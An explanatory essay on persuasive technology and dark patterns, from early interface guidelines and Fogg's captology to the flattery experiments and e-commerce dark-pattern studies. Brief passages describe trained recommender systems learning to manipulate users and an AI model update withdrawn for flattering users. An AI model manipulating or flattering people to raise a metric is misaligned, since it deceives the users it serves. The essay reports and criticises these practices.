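# Persuasive technology, dark patterns and the ideal of interfaces that do not steer their users

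## The ideal of an interface that leaves the choice to its user

A user interface is the part of a computer system that a person sees and operates, such as menus, buttons and forms, or the conversation in a chatbot. Under the non-steering ideal, which designers have taught one another since the 1980s, an interface should carry out the user's aims and leave the choice of those aims to the user. Persuasive technology uses the same menus and buttons to change what people think or do. It overlaps with dark patterns, which are interface designs that benefit a service by coercing, steering or deceiving users into decisions they did not intend.

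The two traditions have coexisted for as long as shops have sold things on the web. This raises the question of whether interactive systems normally leave the choice to their users, with dark patterns as a deviation, or do so only where a designer chose to build them that way.

### A form with one box already ticked

An airline's online booking form offers travel insurance near the bottom, with the box already ticked. A customer who does not want insurance has to notice the offer and clear the box. Some customers miss it, so the airline sells more policies than it would if the box started empty.

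Steering means influencing a user's choice towards an outcome that the system or its owner favours, whether or not the user would favour it. By this definition, the pre-ticked insurance box steers both the customer who wanted insurance anyway and the one who discovers the charge on her card statement. The objective is the quantity that somebody is trying to raise, here the number of policies sold. The tactic is the design that raises it by influencing the user, here the pre-ticked box.

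In most forms of this kind, a person decided to tick the box in advance. Suppose instead that the airline trains a program to raise insurance sales by varying the form's layout and learning from what customers buy. After enough customers, the program may settle on ticking the box. This is learned steering, because the airline chose the objective but no employee devised the tactic. Designers, by contrast, generally devise dark patterns themselves. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a system that learns from clicks, watch time or approval may raise them by manipulating people. Its example is a video recommender that leads users into a long series and keeps them there because they have already put hours into it. A system with an incentive to steer may still not do so, since with too little data or training it may never find a tactic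 that works.

The airline's form can also illustrate four kinds of influence. The airline informs its customer when it only shows her the price and terms of the policy. It persuades her when it argues openly for the policy, so that she knows it is trying to influence her and can agree or refuse. It manipulates her when it influences her decision without her noticing, as the tick does. It coerces her when it leaves her only one acceptable option, for instance if it is the only airline on her route and refuses to sell a ticket without the policy.

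Carroll and colleagues draw these lines according to whether the person is aware of the influence and assents to it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, likewise define online manipulation as covert influence on another person's decisions. But covertness is an imperfect test. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, point to guilt trips, which can work openly. An airline that labels the empty box "I will gamble with my family's holiday" hides nothing. True information can also be used to manipulate, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of someone who tries to keep a traveller off a plane by telling her about real recent crashes.

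Steering is a wider term than any of these, because an owner can steer by open persuasion as well as by manipulation or force. BJ Fogg, who named the study of persuasive computers, defines persuasion so as to exclude deception and coercion. Calling something steering also leaves open whether it did harm, so we can decide whether the airline steered its customer without settling how manipulation affects autonomy. Susser and colleagues see manipulation chiefly as a threat to autonomy, but *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that a person can fall for a manipulation and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy has to show it empirically.

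### What the guidelines asked of designers

Apple stated the ideal in its early guidelines for developers: "The user, not the computer, initiates and controls all actions." In their textbook *Human-Computer Interaction*, Dix, Finlay and colleagues quote this line and ask students where software breaks it. Their answer is the dialog box, a small window that reports an error and blocks everything else until the user dismisses it, though they think this exception is justified.

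Apple later allowed an exception of its own, in wording that appears in UXmatters' *First Do No Harm* (2009). Apple objected that applications put the computer in control when they offer only the alternatives their makers consider good for the user, or spare the user detailed decisions. It advised developers to confine this approach to parts of the interface meant for novices. Apple was warning against overprotective design here, and did not address designers who hide an option because it would cost the company money.

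Other guidelines gave similar advice. On a page titled *User in Control*, Microsoft told Windows developers that users should always feel in control of the software and never controlled by it. The *Guidelines for Designing User Interface Software*, which Smith and Mosier compiled in 1986, called for actual control as well as the feeling of it. As a general principle, the user should decide what needs doing and when, though they allowed for exceptions in jobs such as air traffic control, where the work sets the pace.

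Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has kept a list of rules for designers since 1985. Shneiderman (2016), in *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design*, gives the seventh as "Keep users in control". Its older name, "Support internal locus of control", appears in Trinity University's *Golden Rules of Interface Design* (1999). Experienced users, he writes, want to feel that they are in charge and that the interface responds to them. They dislike surprises, tedious data entry, and difficulty getting the information or result they want. The rule requires designers to be competent and considerate, but does not address what their employers want.

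The ticked box mostly meets these standards. The customer started the booking herself, nothing interrupted her, and she can undo the tick with one click, so she reaches the confirmation page feeling in charge. The stricter wordings do rule the box out, because the designer made a decision that belonged to her. But Smith and Mosier argue for user control on the grounds that people who lack it feel frustrated or threatened, work less productively, or stop using the system. That gives designers a good reason to offer control when their success depends on the user's satisfaction, but not when they profit from a box that the user never notices.

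### Agents and the question of whom they serve

Software that acts on its own initiative fits the ideal less easily. Shneiderman and Maes debated such software at two conferences (*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, 1997). Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, his own term for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, see the effect at once and can reverse it. He showed FilmFinder, which displays some 1,500 films as dots arranged by year and popularity. Users move sliders to narrow the set, and titles appear when fewer than 25 films remain. Shneiderman wanted users to be able to predict what a system would do, because he thought only then would they take responsibility for what they did with it. The press release for CHI 97 (1997), the conference that hosted the second debate, presented his case as a claim that people want control and a sense of accomplishment.

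Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, thought that the web had become too large and changeable for this, and its users too untrained, so they would have to delegate tasks to software agents. Her agents learned a person's habits and interests, ran while the person did something else, and made suggestions unasked. In Kasbah, a marketplace from her laboratory, a student could tell an agent to sell a second-hand CD within two months, starting at $12 and going no lower than $9. Maes held that users must understand what an agent does and be able to hand over tasks without ever feeling out of control.

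By the end the two debaters agreed on a good deal, including an unstated assumption that a software agent would work for its user. Maes compared such an agent to a travel agent who books a ticket and a mechanic who repairs a car. Travel agents may take commission from hotels, and some mechanics do unnecessary repairs, but neither debater asked whether a software agent might also serve someone other than its user. Maes had by then founded a company, Firefly, whose agent recommended entertainment, but they did not discuss whether it might favour one film over another for money.

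Shneiderman came closest when he complained that human-like characters on the screen deceive users, but he meant this as a fault of design. In a note to the published debate, he describes how a colleague of Maes's borrowed his autofocus camera and took a roll of blurred pictures. He accepts some of the blame for instructing the colleague poorly, and says that the photographer may also be to blame, as may the manufacturer for a poor design. He does not consider that a manufacturer might gain from blurred pictures.

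Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, proposed in 1999 to combine the two approaches, and gave a rule for when software should act unasked. His test system at Microsoft, LookOut, read each email that the user opened and estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule an appointment. It could then open the calendar or wait. Horvitz assigned a utility, a value between zero and one, to each of the four possible outcomes, and compared two sums:

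Expected utility of acting = *p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted)

Expected utility of waiting = *p* × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(wait, unwanted)

The system should act when acting has a higher expected utility than waiting. This is the case when *p*, the probability that the user wants the action, exceeds the threshold *p*\* = C / (B + C). Here B is the benefit of a wanted action, u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted), and C is the harm of an unwanted one, u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). An interruption does more harm when the user is deep in other work, which raises C and the threshold. Horvitz also let the system ask first, which is typically the best choice when *p* lies in a middle range. LookOut came with default utilities, which users could change.

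Horvitz's paper states more exactly than the other source texts what a designer owes the user: the system should act only when acting has greater expected value for the user than doing nothing. Horvitz wanted the system to behave like a "benevolent assistant", and he modelled LookOut on a courteous butler who withdraws when the master is busy. Whether the system is benevolent, however, depends on the four numbers used to calculate expected value rather than on the formula itself.

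Suppose, with invented figures, that B is 0.4 and C is 0.6, so the threshold is 0.6. If the software's owner earns a fee whenever the calendar opens, and a designer adds 0.3 for that fee to both of the utilities of acting, B becomes 0.7, C becomes 0.3, and the threshold falls to 0.3. The second system would interrupt a user who has a 40% chance of wanting the calendar, while the first would not, though both apply Horvitz's rule correctly. This still matters to anyone building such systems. Mutlu's course slides from spring 2026 present Horvitz's paper as the foundational framework for software that acts unasked.

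### The thesis and four questions to test it

Working web designers seem to have shared the researchers' assumption, or at least to have avoided the subject. According to List Apart's *Dark Patterns*, they had never talked about deception until recently and had no vocabulary for it. The site darkpatterns.org opened in August 2010 to supply one. In the same year, Conti and Sobiesk began *Malicious Interface Design* with the ideal that interface design helps people accomplish their tasks, then examined the opposite, interfaces deliberately built to work against the user. They found that such interfaces were common, particularly on the web.

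This suggests that where interfaces did not steer their users, it was because their designers held back, not because the interfaces were interactive. The components of a helpful interface can also be built to steer, and people have deliberately and successfully built them that way.

Shneiderman's rules make the first step somewhat plausible. He advises designers to grey out menu items that do not apply, and a company could grey out the one that ends a subscription. He also advises them to make actions easy to reverse. A "roach motel" is a subscription that is very easy to start and much harder to cancel, and it can be built entirely from components that an honest subscription page also uses.

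The second step requires evidence that designers steer users deliberately and that the steering succeeds, not just examples of interfaces that work badly for their users. Tate, Conti and colleagues, in *Evaluating Adversarial Interfaces*, distinguish adversarial design from bad design by the designer's deliberate attempt to manipulate users or subvert their intentions. But if steering drove users away, companies that tried it would lose business, and non-steering interfaces would still be the norm, whatever their designers intended. Sales figures and experiments are needed to settle whether it does. The opposite objection is that every interface steers and the ideal never described anything real.

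If the thesis holds, learned steering poses a problem that the guidelines did not foresee. A designer who thinks of using a ticked box can decide against it, but when a program finds that tactic, the team can keep a commitment not to use it only if someone looks at what the program is doing and recognises the tactic.

We can see the difference in any particular case by asking who set the objective, who found the tactic, who knew about it, and who gained. When a person designed the form, a manager wanted more insurance sales, a designer thought of the pre-ticked box, both knew about it, and the airline gained. When a program arranged the form, the manager wanted the same thing and the airline still gained, but the program found the tactic through training, and possibly nobody at the airline knew about it.

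*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several places to look for intention, including the designers, the product, the user and the foreseeable effects, but concedes that the matter becomes more complicated when a deep-learning system acts independently of its designer. Carroll and colleagues apply the word "intent" to a system when it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They add that designers are still responsible for the safety of systems whose behaviour they cannot fully predict.

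## Stanford's programme on computers built to persuade

At the 1997 conference where Shneiderman and Maes held their second debate, BJ Fogg of Stanford University ran a meeting about computers designed to change their users. His proposal for the meeting, *Captology* (1997), introduced its title as a name for the study of "computers as persuasive technologies". Fogg noted that work in advertising, education and health promotion had already touched on the subject for years, though not as its main concern.

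Fogg's examples were benign. He wanted to learn how to design a CD-ROM that entices children to eat more fruit and vegetables, a pocket organiser that motivates students to spend their money wisely, and a web agent that persuades a retired couple to keep working on a home page when it seems difficult. Apple had warned developers against deciding what was good for the user, but Fogg proposed to study how to do this well.

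Fogg started the Stanford Persuasive Technology Lab in the same year. *Persuasive Computing* (Fogg, Berdichevsky and Tester, 1998) reports that a second meeting, in 1998, drew just over 40 people, about half of them from industry. One speaker came from a company that was using these ideas to help people stop smoking and manage stress. Fogg also set out the field's definitions that year in a conference paper, which he later expanded into a book, *Persuasive Technology* (2003).

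### Where a computer gets its intent

Fogg's 1998 conference paper *Persuasive Computers* defines persuasion as "an attempt to shape, reinforce, or change behaviors, feelings, or thoughts". An attempt requires intent, so a rainstorm that makes people buy umbrellas does not persuade them to. Fogg adds that the storm might qualify as a persuasive tactic if an umbrella manufacturer could cause the rain.

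Machines have no intentions in Fogg's view, so a computer can be persuasive only by inheriting an intention from a person. He distinguishes three ways in which this happens:

- **Endogenous intent** comes from the people who make the technology. The makers of the Health Hero video games designed them to persuade children to develop good health habits.
- **Exogenous intent** comes from a person who supplies the technology to somebody else. A mother gives her son an electronic organiser in the hope that he will become more organised.
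- **Autogenous intent** comes from the user. Someone buys a calorie-counting computer to change his own eating.

One product can reflect more than one of these kinds of intent. Fogg concedes that people often see intent where there is none or miss it where it exists.

Autogenous intent fits the non-steering ideal quite well because the person with the calorie counter chose the aim and the device serves it, so captology as a whole did not oppose that ideal. But Fogg advised researchers to focus on endogenous intent, because the makers then build the persuasive strategy into the product, whereas persuasion through a gift or a purchase depends heavily on circumstances outside the product.

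An airline that pre-ticks the insurance box on its booking form to sell more policies gives the form endogenous intent. The same holds if a program learned in training to tick the box, because the airline built the program to change what customers buy. Fogg requires that somebody intended to change behaviour or attitudes, but not that anybody devised the tactic.

Fogg's definition is less helpful when training a program has an effect nobody intended. Suppose a news site trains a program to choose articles that readers will click, and the readers' political views gradually harden. The site intended the clicks but not the change in views, so Fogg's definition would not count that change as persuasion. His book defends this position under the heading "Persuasion Is Based on Intentions, Not Outcomes". Lawmakers regulating manipulative design face the same choice between intent and effect.

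Fogg's 1998 definition, unlike his later one, also does not exclude deception and coercion. At the time he treated honesty as a duty of persuaders, so a computer that deceived its users could still count as persuasive.

### Tools, media and social actors

Fogg's second scheme, the functional triad, sorts persuasive computers by the role they play for the user. A computer used as a tool makes something easier or supplies information. A heart-rate monitor, for example, sounds an alarm when the wearer's pulse leaves a chosen range. A computer used as a medium provides an experience. In *HIV Roulette*, an exhibit at a San Francisco museum, visitors made imaginary choices about sex and saw how these would affect their chances of infection. As a social actor, a computer prompts people to respond as they would to another person. A character in a children's CD-ROM called *5-A-Day Adventures* encouraged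 users to eat vegetables and praised them when they did.

Fogg applies both schemes to one example, a device to get office staff to recycle more paper. As a tool, it could weigh the paper in the recycling bin and calculate how many trees the office has saved. As a medium, it could show a picture of a tree that grows as the bin fills, so that people see the link between their actions and the result. As a social actor, it could thank people aloud each time they add paper. Fogg's more extreme suggestion is a tree with a face that smiles or tells funny stories.

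This device has endogenous intent because its designers want people to recycle, and exogenous intent because the managers who install it want the same. It would have autogenous intent only if the whole organisation, not just its management, chose to adopt it. An employee who walks up to the bin sees the same thing in each case. The triad describes the tactic and the scheme of intents describes who wanted it, so a designer can choose a tactic without thinking about whose intent it serves.

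In *Persuasive Technology*, Fogg divides persuasive tools into seven types, some of which would suit a recycling bin and an airline equally well. "Reduction" persuades by making an action simpler, "tunneling" leads the user through a fixed sequence of steps, and "suggestion" intervenes at the right time. The airline's form uses all three, because it lets the customer buy insurance by doing nothing, within a sequence of booking steps, while she is thinking about her trip. The other four types are tailoring, self-monitoring, surveillance and conditioning, which rewards the behaviour the designer wants.

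Fogg also lists the advantages computers have over human persuaders. They are more persistent, and they can let people remain anonymous, handle huge volumes of data, use many modes of presentation, reach large numbers of people and be present everywhere.

### Praise with nothing behind it

Fogg and his Stanford colleague Clifford Nass had meanwhile tested whether people respond to a computer as a social actor. In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked on a task with a computer. It gave each person either what the experimenters called sincere praise, flattery (insincere praise), or generic feedback.

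The task was a guessing game, which Miura and Nittono describe in more detail in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*. The player thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions and then guessed. When it guessed wrong, the player typed in a new question that would help it do better, and the computer commented on that question. The praise and flattery groups differed only in what the experimenters had told them. Players in the praise group believed the comments had some basis, while those in the flattery group knew they had none.

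Fogg and Nass measured the players' mood, how well they thought they had done, and what they thought of the interaction and the computer. The flattered players gave higher ratings than the generic-feedback group on every measure, although they knew the compliments had nothing to do with their work. Their responses resembled those of the players who believed the praise. The study took place 28 years before OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users.

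The experiment had only about 14 people in each group, and it measured only what people reported about themselves and the computer. It did not test whether flattered people would act differently. Fogg and Nass studied behaviour in a companion experiment with 76 people, *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (1997), based on the social rule that people should help those who have helped them.

In the first part of the experiment, a computer appeared to search the web for information each participant needed, and returned very useful or mediocre results. For the second part, half the participants stayed at the same computer and half moved to an identical one. They could then help the computer by comparing colours on its screen for as long as they liked. Among those who had received very useful results, the people who stayed completed an average of 11.0 comparisons, against 5.9 for those who moved,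 and worked for 104 seconds instead of 60. They also made fewer mistakes. Among those who had received mediocre results, the people who stayed made more mistakes than those who moved.

Fogg and Nass drew practical advice from this. A system may be able to benefit from the rule without doing extra work for its user, they write, because a designer could present the existing work as a favour. If the system has performed badly, the designer could bring in a different software agent for the next task so that the user does not retaliate. They leave it to further research and debate to determine when such persuasion is beneficial and ethical.

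Later experiments had more mixed results. *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (Johnson and Gardner, 2005) describes an earlier study by Johnson, Gardner and Wiles in which flattery from a computer worked on people with long experience of computers but not on people with little. The experienced users tended to believe what the computer told them, felt better for it and judged its performance more favourably. Most people in an informal survey had expected the reverse, reasoning that experienced users would be more aware that they were dealing with a machine.

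Johnson and Gardner's own experiment, with 60 students, also went against the Stanford results on teamwork. Nass and his colleagues had found that people were more open to a computer's advice when it was on their team. Johnson and Gardner's experienced users followed the computer's advice less when it was a teammate, and thought less of its information.

Miura and Nittono ran the guessing game again at Hiroshima University, with some changes. They compared flattering messages with critical ones and with no messages, and analysed the answers of 50 students. The flattered students felt calmer than the others, but they liked the computer no better than those who received no messages did. These two groups rated its friendliness at 4.61 and 4.58 out of 7 respectively, while the criticised students rated it at 3.69. When the computer then asked for help with entering more data, the type of message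 made no significant difference to how much the students offered to do.

In another of their experiments, 72 students took a quiz in which the computer sometimes suggested that an answer was wrong. Flattered students were no more likely to change their minds, and some found the compliments hard to believe or irritating. Miura and Nittono conclude that a computer's messages can affect how people feel but may be too weak to change what they do. Shechtman and Horowitz's *Media Inequality in Conversation* also disputes the general claim that people treat computers as they treat one another, based on an experiment with text conversations.

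These experiments suggest that baseless praise from a computer can improve people's mood but does not reliably make them like the computer more. The best evidence of a change in behaviour comes from the reciprocity experiment, in which people did a few dozen seconds of harmless extra work in a laboratory. Persuading someone to buy insurance is very different, and none of these studies followed people into ordinary life.

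Nass continued to look for tactics of this kind. *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, by Nass and Yen, describes his redesign of Clippy, the animated paperclip that offered help in Microsoft's software. Nass had searched the social-science literature for ways unpopular people make friends, and the most powerful he found was to create a scapegoat. His new Clippy asked whether its advice had helped, and if the user clicked "no", it acted angry and suggested complaining to Microsoft. A designer could use this tactic to make people like an assistant without improving its poor advice.

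### The behaviour model and the Facebook class

Fogg next proposed a general account of when people act. In *A behavior model for persuasive design* (2009), he argued that a person performs a behaviour only if she is sufficiently motivated, able to do it, and triggered to do it, all at the same time. On his website's *Fogg Behavior Model* page, he now calls the trigger a prompt and adds that when a behaviour does not occur, at least one of the three factors is missing.

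Designers can use this as a checklist. If people have installed an exercise program but do not use it, they may not want to exercise, the program may be too hard to use, or nothing may remind them at a time when they could exercise. Each problem needs a different remedy, so a reminder will not help someone who cannot work the program.

A designer can also use the same checklist to prevent a behaviour. A customer who does not want travel insurance has a motive to clear the ticked box and can do it with one click, but nothing prompts her. A roach-motel subscription reduces ability instead. The subscriber wants to leave and remembers to try, but the process is hard enough that she gives up partway. Fogg's model applies to these designs as readily as to the exercise program, because it takes the target behaviour as given, whoever chose it.

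Two years before he published the model, Fogg taught a Stanford course in which students were to study the psychology of Facebook by building applications for it. Facebook was then opening its site to games and other applications by outside developers. It wanted these to keep users on the site and clicking on advertisements, according to the Connected Learning Alliance (2011). The *Deccan Herald* describes the homework as devising an app, getting people to use it, and repeating.

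In the autumn of 2007, 75 students working in teams of three built apps, many of them "sort of silly", that had 16 million users in total within ten weeks, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in Isegoria's *The Facebook Class* (2011). One team's app, Send Hotness, earned $3,000 a day and grew into a company that later sold for a six-figure sum. It gained users and money faster than any other app in the class, according to Business Standard (2011). Facebook took no active part in the course, but some of its engineers attended sessions, and one said that it felt like an incubator for new companies.

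Fogg told students to build simple apps, distribute them quickly and perfect them later. By 2011 this had become standard practice among entrepreneurs and investors in Silicon Valley and beyond, according to GOOD. A team that works this way uses its user numbers to decide which ideas to keep, but these numbers only measure whether people used the app, not whether they were glad they did.

The class is poor evidence for any particular theory of persuasion. It had no comparison group, the apps were free, and the students released them on a platform where new material was in demand. The total of 16 million may also count people more than once if they used several apps. But the class does show that small teams of students with little money could change what very large numbers of people did on a website within one term.

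Fogg set the objective of winning users, and the students looked for tactics, knowing what they were trying to do. Some students gained money and careers, and Facebook gained reasons for people to stay on its site. The users gained some free entertainment. It is harder to say whether they lost anything, because the reports about the class are about its students.

### Rules the field wrote for itself

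Fogg had raised the matter of ethics from the start. In the 1998 paper he asks designers at least to avoid deception, respect privacy and enhance personal freedom, and he analyses four questionable technologies by listing who stands to gain and who stands to lose:

| Technology | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| A slot machine whose animation and narration make gambling more compelling | The manufacturer and casinos | Individuals, who lose money and time |
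| A system that records what employees do on the web | The company | Employees, who lose privacy and trust |
| A system that checks whether restaurant staff wash their hands | The restaurant's customers | Employees, who lose privacy and trust |
| An installer that seems to require registration, then dials the company and passes on personal information | The company | Users, who lose personal information |

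The installer in the last row is a dark pattern, described twelve years before web designers had a word for it. Fogg calls the analysis highly subjective. It also omits the fact that the installer's user does not know what is happening. A company could pay each user a fair price for the data and balance the table while still misleading her about the registration. In the book, Fogg extended the analysis to seven steps. In the last step, the analysts acknowledge their own values and assumptions.

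Fogg gave researchers a separate duty to act as watchdogs for technology users and for their own profession. He said they should identify persuasive technologies and the strategies in them, examine their intended and unintended effects, disclose what they find, and take or advocate action against anything harmful. This was an unusual demand of a field that was also proposing new persuasive products, and he did not provide for anyone to watch the researchers.

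The 1998 meeting had an ethics group of about 12 people, led by Daniel Berdichevsky. Fogg and colleagues report that the group held designers and those who put a technology to use responsible for any wrongdoing, because a computer can be a social actor without being a moral one. Its members worried about children, the elderly and uninformed adults. One of their examples of bad persuasive technology was an imaginary doll that coaxes secrets out of children, perhaps by sharing its own, and then tells their parents.

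In 1999 Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander, who had helped to lead another group at the meeting, proposed eight rules for designers in a magazine article. The Stanford Persuasive Technology Lab counts the article among its own work, and Fogg edited the issue in which it appeared. Three rules concern aims and results. Designers should not pursue an outcome that would be unethical without the technology, or act from a motive that would be unethical in ordinary persuasion. They must also take responsibility for every outcome they could reasonably have predicted. Two more rules protect privacy and call for particular scrutiny of any system that passes personal information to a third party.

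The remaining three rules deal with honesty and fairness. A persuasive technology must not misinform, even for a good end. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander give the example of bathroom scales that understate a teenage girl's weight to protect her from an eating disorder. They reject the design, partly because people who discover that one machine has misinformed them may stop trusting others. Designers should also disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes. The last rule, which the two call the golden rule, is that nobody should try to persuade others of something they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves.

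Unlike Shneiderman and Maes, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander considered that software might serve someone other than its user. They imagined a financial program whose makers had arranged with certain companies to promote their shares. They held the program's makers and buyers responsible, but not the program itself. They also assigned responsibility to the person who follows its advice, because she makes the final choice. Holding her responsible is reasonable if she knows that the program is trying to persuade her, but much less so if she believes its advice is neutral.

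An exception weakens the disclosure rule. Designers may withhold disclosure when it would "significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal", and they judge for themselves whether it would. An airline could argue that insuring travellers is an ethical goal and that a notice explaining the ticked box would undermine it. The golden rule might still forbid this, but a manager who thinks everybody should have insurance could say in good faith that he would consent to the same treatment.

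In *Captology*, a critical review of Fogg's book, Atkinson (2006) praised the book as a formative work but took up another reviewer's complaint that it left out specific ethical matters. She wanted a stricter standard, and her basic rule was that designers should reveal their intent when the user first engages with the program. She also proposed the word "compusuasion" for unintended changes in behaviour or attitude that a persuasive design causes. Fogg's definition of persuasion excluded such changes, though he did ask researchers to look for side effects.

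Other critics questioned whether persuasion was the right standard. Spahn (2011), in *And Lead Us (Not) into Persuasion*, places persuasion between manipulating people and convincing them. He derives his guidelines from discourse ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that bases rules on what people already accept when they argue with one another. On this approach, a persuasive device is part of a conversation, and its designer has some of the same obligations to the user that a speaker has to a listener.

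Disclosure does little when a program, rather than a designer, finds the tactic. Under Atkinson's rule, a designer would announce that she aims to sell insurance but would not mention a ticked box she did not know about. The 1999 rule on predictable outcomes works better here, because a company that trains a program to raise sales can reasonably predict that the program may do so in an unwelcome way.

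Fogg's answer to the ethical worries was education. He argued in 1998 that people who learn how computers persuade can adopt such technologies to improve their own lives and recognise when a technology is using a tactic on them. The lab's later statement, which Fogg signed, cites a long record of such teaching and a video made in 2006 to warn the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, about problems including the political use of persuasion profiles. Fogg also says in the statement that he has championed his former student Tristan Harris, who became known for criticising persuasive technology.

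Education probably helps with tactics that depend on the user not noticing, such as pre-ticked boxes, because someone who has learned about them will look for them. But Fogg's own experiment with Nass suggests a limit, because the flattered players knew the compliments were meaningless and responded to them anyway. A course on flattery might have protected them better than a sentence of instructions did. The teaching also reached designers and users unequally, since the Facebook class trained 75 people to build apps that 16 million people used.

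In the same statement, Fogg writes that the lab has moved on from persuasive technology to designing for healthy behaviour change. He asks designers to help people succeed at "doing what they already want to do", which is close to the ideal of not steering users. This goal fits the man who buys a calorie counter for himself better than it fits the products with built-in persuasive aims that Fogg urged researchers to study in 1998.

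## Dark patterns in online shopping and the Amazon Prime case

Fogg had asked researchers to expose harmful persuasive technology. On the commercial web, Harry Brignull, a working designer, did much of this. Brignull, who has a doctorate in cognitive science, coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 and founded darkpatterns.org, according to Deceptive Patterns' *Dr Harry Brignull*. The site, now called deceptive.design, publicly catalogued the tactics with examples from real companies. A List Apart explained that the site's purpose was to name and shame the companies as well as their interfaces.

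In *A paraphrased transcript of my talk at SMX Munich 2013* (2013), Brignull reported that the site had had modest success. The press featured it every few months, and a few companies had improved their designs out of embarrassment. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later used his vocabulary when it sued Amazon in 2023, accusing the company of "confirmshaming" and of using a "roach motel".

In the same talk, Brignull said that dark patterns are often "conversion rate optimisation projects that have gone wrong" in an unhealthy working environment. A site's conversion rate is the share of its visitors who buy something or sign up, and optimisation means raising it. On this account, a team may create a dark pattern without setting out to cheat anyone if it is trying to raise the conversion rate and nobody is in a position to object to its methods.

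### How five common patterns work

In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) searched about 11,000 online shops for dark patterns. The examples here come from the paper's web summary.

A low-stock message may lead a shopper to buy before comparing prices, because people tend to read scarcity as a sign that others want the product and they dislike missing a chance. If the message is true, it is also useful information, but orthofeet.com showed it on every product and gave no quantity.

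Countdown timers similarly use a deadline to rush customers. JustFab, a clothing shop, showed a one-hour countdown beside an offer that remained valid after the hour was up, so customers who hurried had less time to think and gained nothing.

In confirmshaming, a shop words the option to decline so that users have to say something foolish or unpleasant about themselves to click it. They can still decline, but some people will hand over an email address or accept an offer to avoid the small discomfort.

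Other patterns exploit what people have learned from honest interfaces. Shoppers are used to ticking a box to accept something and ignoring it to decline. New Balance's British site had a box that they needed to tick to refuse, so those who ignored it accepted by default. Greenfingers, a garden shop, greyed out its opt-out although the option still worked. Users who had learned that greyed-out options are normally unavailable could think they had no way to opt out.

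With "sneak into basket", the shop adds a product the customer did not choose. Cellular Outfitter used a pre-ticked box to add a $4.99 screen protector, much as the airline's form adds insurance. Avas Flowers added a $3.99 greeting card even when the customer had asked for none. The tactic relies on people assuming that their basket contains only what they put there. The cost of the added product appears on the bill.

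### A count of dark patterns in 11,000 shops

Mathur and colleagues began with the 361,102 most visited websites and narrowed them to 11,286 English-language shops, according to *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022). Their program imitated a shopper by opening product pages, adding items to the basket and proceeding towards the checkout. It collected text from about 53,000 product pages. This was too much to read, so they used software to group similar text, then checked the groups for dark patterns by hand.

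They found 1,818 instances on 1,254 sites, or about 11.1% of the shops. Adding up the figures for each type gives these totals:

| Category | Instances | Commonest type |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | 679 | Low-stock messages (632) |
| Urgency | 481 | Countdown timers (393) |
| Social proof | 325 | Messages about other customers' activity (313) |
| Misdirection | 270 | Confirmshaming (169) |
| Obstruction | 31 | Subscriptions that are hard to cancel (31) |
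| Sneaking | 26 | Hidden subscriptions (14) |
| Forced action | 6 | Forced enrolment (6) |

More than four-fifths of the instances were messages about scarcity, deadlines or other customers. A shop can add such a message to a page without redesigning the page or even writing the message itself. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 companies that supplied ready-made dark patterns to other businesses. A shopkeeper who installs one of these products may know only that it is meant to increase sales, and the people who devised the tactic never meet the customers it affects.

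The true number was almost certainly higher. The method relied on text, so it could miss designs that steer through colour, size or position. It covered only shops in English, and because the program never bought anything, it could not detect what happens to customers after a purchase. It would have missed a subscription that takes six clicks to cancel online, since the "hard to cancel" category covers shops that let people join online but make them phone or email to leave.

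The count is a less reliable measure of deception, because some of the messages were presumably true. ACM Queue reports deceptive countdown timers on 140 shopping sites, whereas Mathur and colleagues found timers, deceptive or not, on 361.

In early 2024, consumer regulators in the International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network examined 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions, and found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of them. This rate is not directly comparable with the 11% found five years earlier, because the regulators looked only at subscription sellers, and people examining a site can notice designs that a text search would miss.

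### What the patterns do to sales

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) reports an experiment with nearly 2,000 American adults that tested whether dark patterns work or merely drive customers away, which we cannot learn by counting them.

As Deceptive Patterns explains, the experiment was disguised as a survey about privacy. Near the end, the researchers told participants that they had been enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, which would cost money after a free period, and gave them a chance to decline. One group saw a plain choice between accepting and declining.

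A second group saw a mild dark pattern. They could accept by clicking a button marked as recommended, or look under "other options" for a way to refuse. The refusal was worded to suggest that they did not care about protecting their data, and those who chose it had to give a reason. In the aggressive version, people who tried to refuse also had to wait on each of several screens about identity theft and then answer a confusingly worded question. Afterwards the researchers told everyone about the deception.

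Strahilevitz presented the results to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022):

| Version | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting people who quit the survey as refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

The difference between the last two columns implies that roughly one in eight people who saw the aggressive version gave up on the survey, compared with about one in 25 for the mild version. According to the University of Chicago Law School, the aggressive version also made people angry, whereas the mild one caused no comparable backlash. A company that wanted repeat customers would therefore do better with the mild version, which more than doubled acceptance while losing little goodwill.

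Less educated participants were significantly more likely than others to accept the plan in the mild version. Even if Fogg was right that education protects people, a company can profit from those with less of it. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz compared individual tactics and found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were particularly effective.

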